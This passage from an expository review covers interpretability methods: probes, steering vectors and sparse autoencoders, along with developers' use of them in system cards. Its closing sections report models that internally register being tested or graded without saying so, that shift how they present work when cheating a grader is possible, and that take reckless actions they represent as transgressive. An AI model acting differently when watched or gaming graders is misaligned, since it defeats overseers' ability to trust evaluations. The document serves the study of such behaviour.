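The tests may be easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. They also made half of each test set high-stakes, but most real conversations probably are not. A probe with a high AUC may still raise many false alarms, as the earlier deception probe on the same Llama model showed.

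### Hundreds of concepts in larger models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, combined a nonlinear predictor with linear concept directions. Their method, the recursive feature machine, works as follows at each layer:

1. Fit a curved predictor that estimates the concept label from how close an activation is to the labelled examples.
2. At each example, compute g, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation.
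3. Average the tables ggᵀ over all examples to get a matrix M, which records the directions that matter most to the predictor.
4. Use M to redefine distance, so that differences along important directions count more, and repeat.
5. Take the main direction of M, its top eigenvector, as the concept vector.

If the prediction depends only on the first neuron, every gradient lies along the first axis, even if the predictor is nonlinear, and so does the concept vector. To detect the concept, another predictor combines readings from all layers.

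The table shows the best F1 score among their activation-based methods on each benchmark. F1 is high when a detector catches most cases and most of its alarms are correct.

| Benchmark | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion | GPT-4o with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks for AI agents | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.127 |
| Toxic messages | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful answers | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.899 |

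The probes scored higher on the larger Llama model on all three benchmarks, but only by 2 to 4 points. The comparison with GPT-4o favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, while GPT-4o was given only a prompt. GPT-4o's score of 0.127 may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

The team later extended the method to 512 concepts, which were fears, moods, experts, personas and fondness for particular places, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. For example, the researchers found a "conspiracy theorist" vector using 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor. At that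 rate, all 512 would take less than nine hours.

The researchers also found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. They tested open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, but had no access to the activations of closed models such as Claude.

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that failures to steer may come from the method rather than the model. The earlier method worked for only 49.3% of the 512 concepts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It always computed the vector at the same formatting token after the user's prompt. Using a token two places earlier raised the success rate for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% but lowered it for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

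Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose a token for each layer by how strongly it attended to the instruction that expressed the concept, which raised the overall success rate to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the strength of this attention. An instruction to act afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear much more than an answer about the colour of the sky, so the two examples should have different labels. With both changes, more than 90% of the concepts worked.

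A small model can seem to lack a direction that a better method would find. The best layers also vary between models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the middle layers attended most to the concept instruction, while larger models showed different patterns. A comparison of model sizes that uses the same token and layers for every model may therefore partly measure how well those choices suit each model.

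*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect of size on detection. Linear probes for six states, such as awareness of being evaluated and the expertise of the audience, had an average accuracy at the best layer of 63% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85% at 14 billion and nearly 100% at 30 billion. But the average was only 74% in Llama 4, which is larger still. These results and Marks and Tegmark's results on truth make it likely that many concepts are easier to detect in larger models, but size is not the only factor.

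### Learning directions without labels

Even if finding a vector takes less than a minute, somebody has to think of the concept and collect examples. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. They are trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength, with all but a few strengths at zero. Researchers then read the texts where a direction is strongest and name it, often with the help of a language model. For activations of 8,192 numbers, computing the strengths of a million directions takes about as much computation as running a million linear probes, or 12% of the 70-billion-parameter model's forward pass.

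In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary improves probes trained on labelled data. They used 113 datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the dictionary directions whose average strength differed most between the two labelled groups, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those strengths. They compared this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations themselves.

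The main test imitated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of data, this researcher would choose the dictionary for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data would fall slightly. The dictionary also gave no average advantage with few examples, unequal groups or wrong labels.

It often did worse when the test data came from a different setting. One direction detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A dictionary direction can therefore respond to fewer inputs than the name a person gives it suggests.

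Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion about safety monitoring in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly because of this result, which was similar to those from AxBench, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the direction that best separated the two mostly responded to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another direction seemed to respond to mistakes in sentences labelled correct. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority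 vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single direction was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the activations.

The researchers could also have found both problems with ordinary probes by examining which tokens or sentences the probes responded to. A dictionary's practical advantage is that one training run provides many directions, often with ready-made descriptions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, says more ambitious versions are worth pursuing but does not endorse the current ones.

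A more basic doubt is whether the directions describe what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the directions with. agarriga discusses work by Heap and colleagues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. In that work, dictionaries with automatic descriptions seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. agarriga suspects that the automatic descriptions are the main cause of this result and expects them to improve.

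### Concept directions in system cards

Developers also use concept directions to examine new models before release, and report the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. A major use is to detect whether a model represents a situation as a test, which its text may not reveal. This matters because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model would behave differently elsewhere.

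Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such internal analyses. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's directions had names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic also used directions for deception, distress and awareness of evaluation to search transcripts from the model's training (*Section 4b* of the notes). A dictionary is useful for this work because researchers can't know in advance everything a new model might do.

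Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether its behavior changed, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Simple directions can be enough for this kind of experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in an earlier Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

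In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it in words. The report also covers Claude Fable 5. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a hidden representation of being graded was present in about 24% of training episodes on coding exercises where cheating the grader was a particular risk. This representation was associated with changes in how the model presented its work, such as more hedging, but not with changes in the code itself.

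The Mythos 5 card also interprets internal evidence as showing that, while taking some reckless actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive. Such evidence can show that the activations represent wrongdoing at that moment, but it is harder to establish that the model is aware of it, for the same reasons that an accurate truth probe does not necessarily reveal what a model believes.

Anthropic also planned to use steering vectors in Fable 5 itself. As thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they were among several safeguards meant to make the model less helpful for developing frontier AI, and users would not have been told when these were active. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and instead had the system visibly switch users doing this work to an older model.
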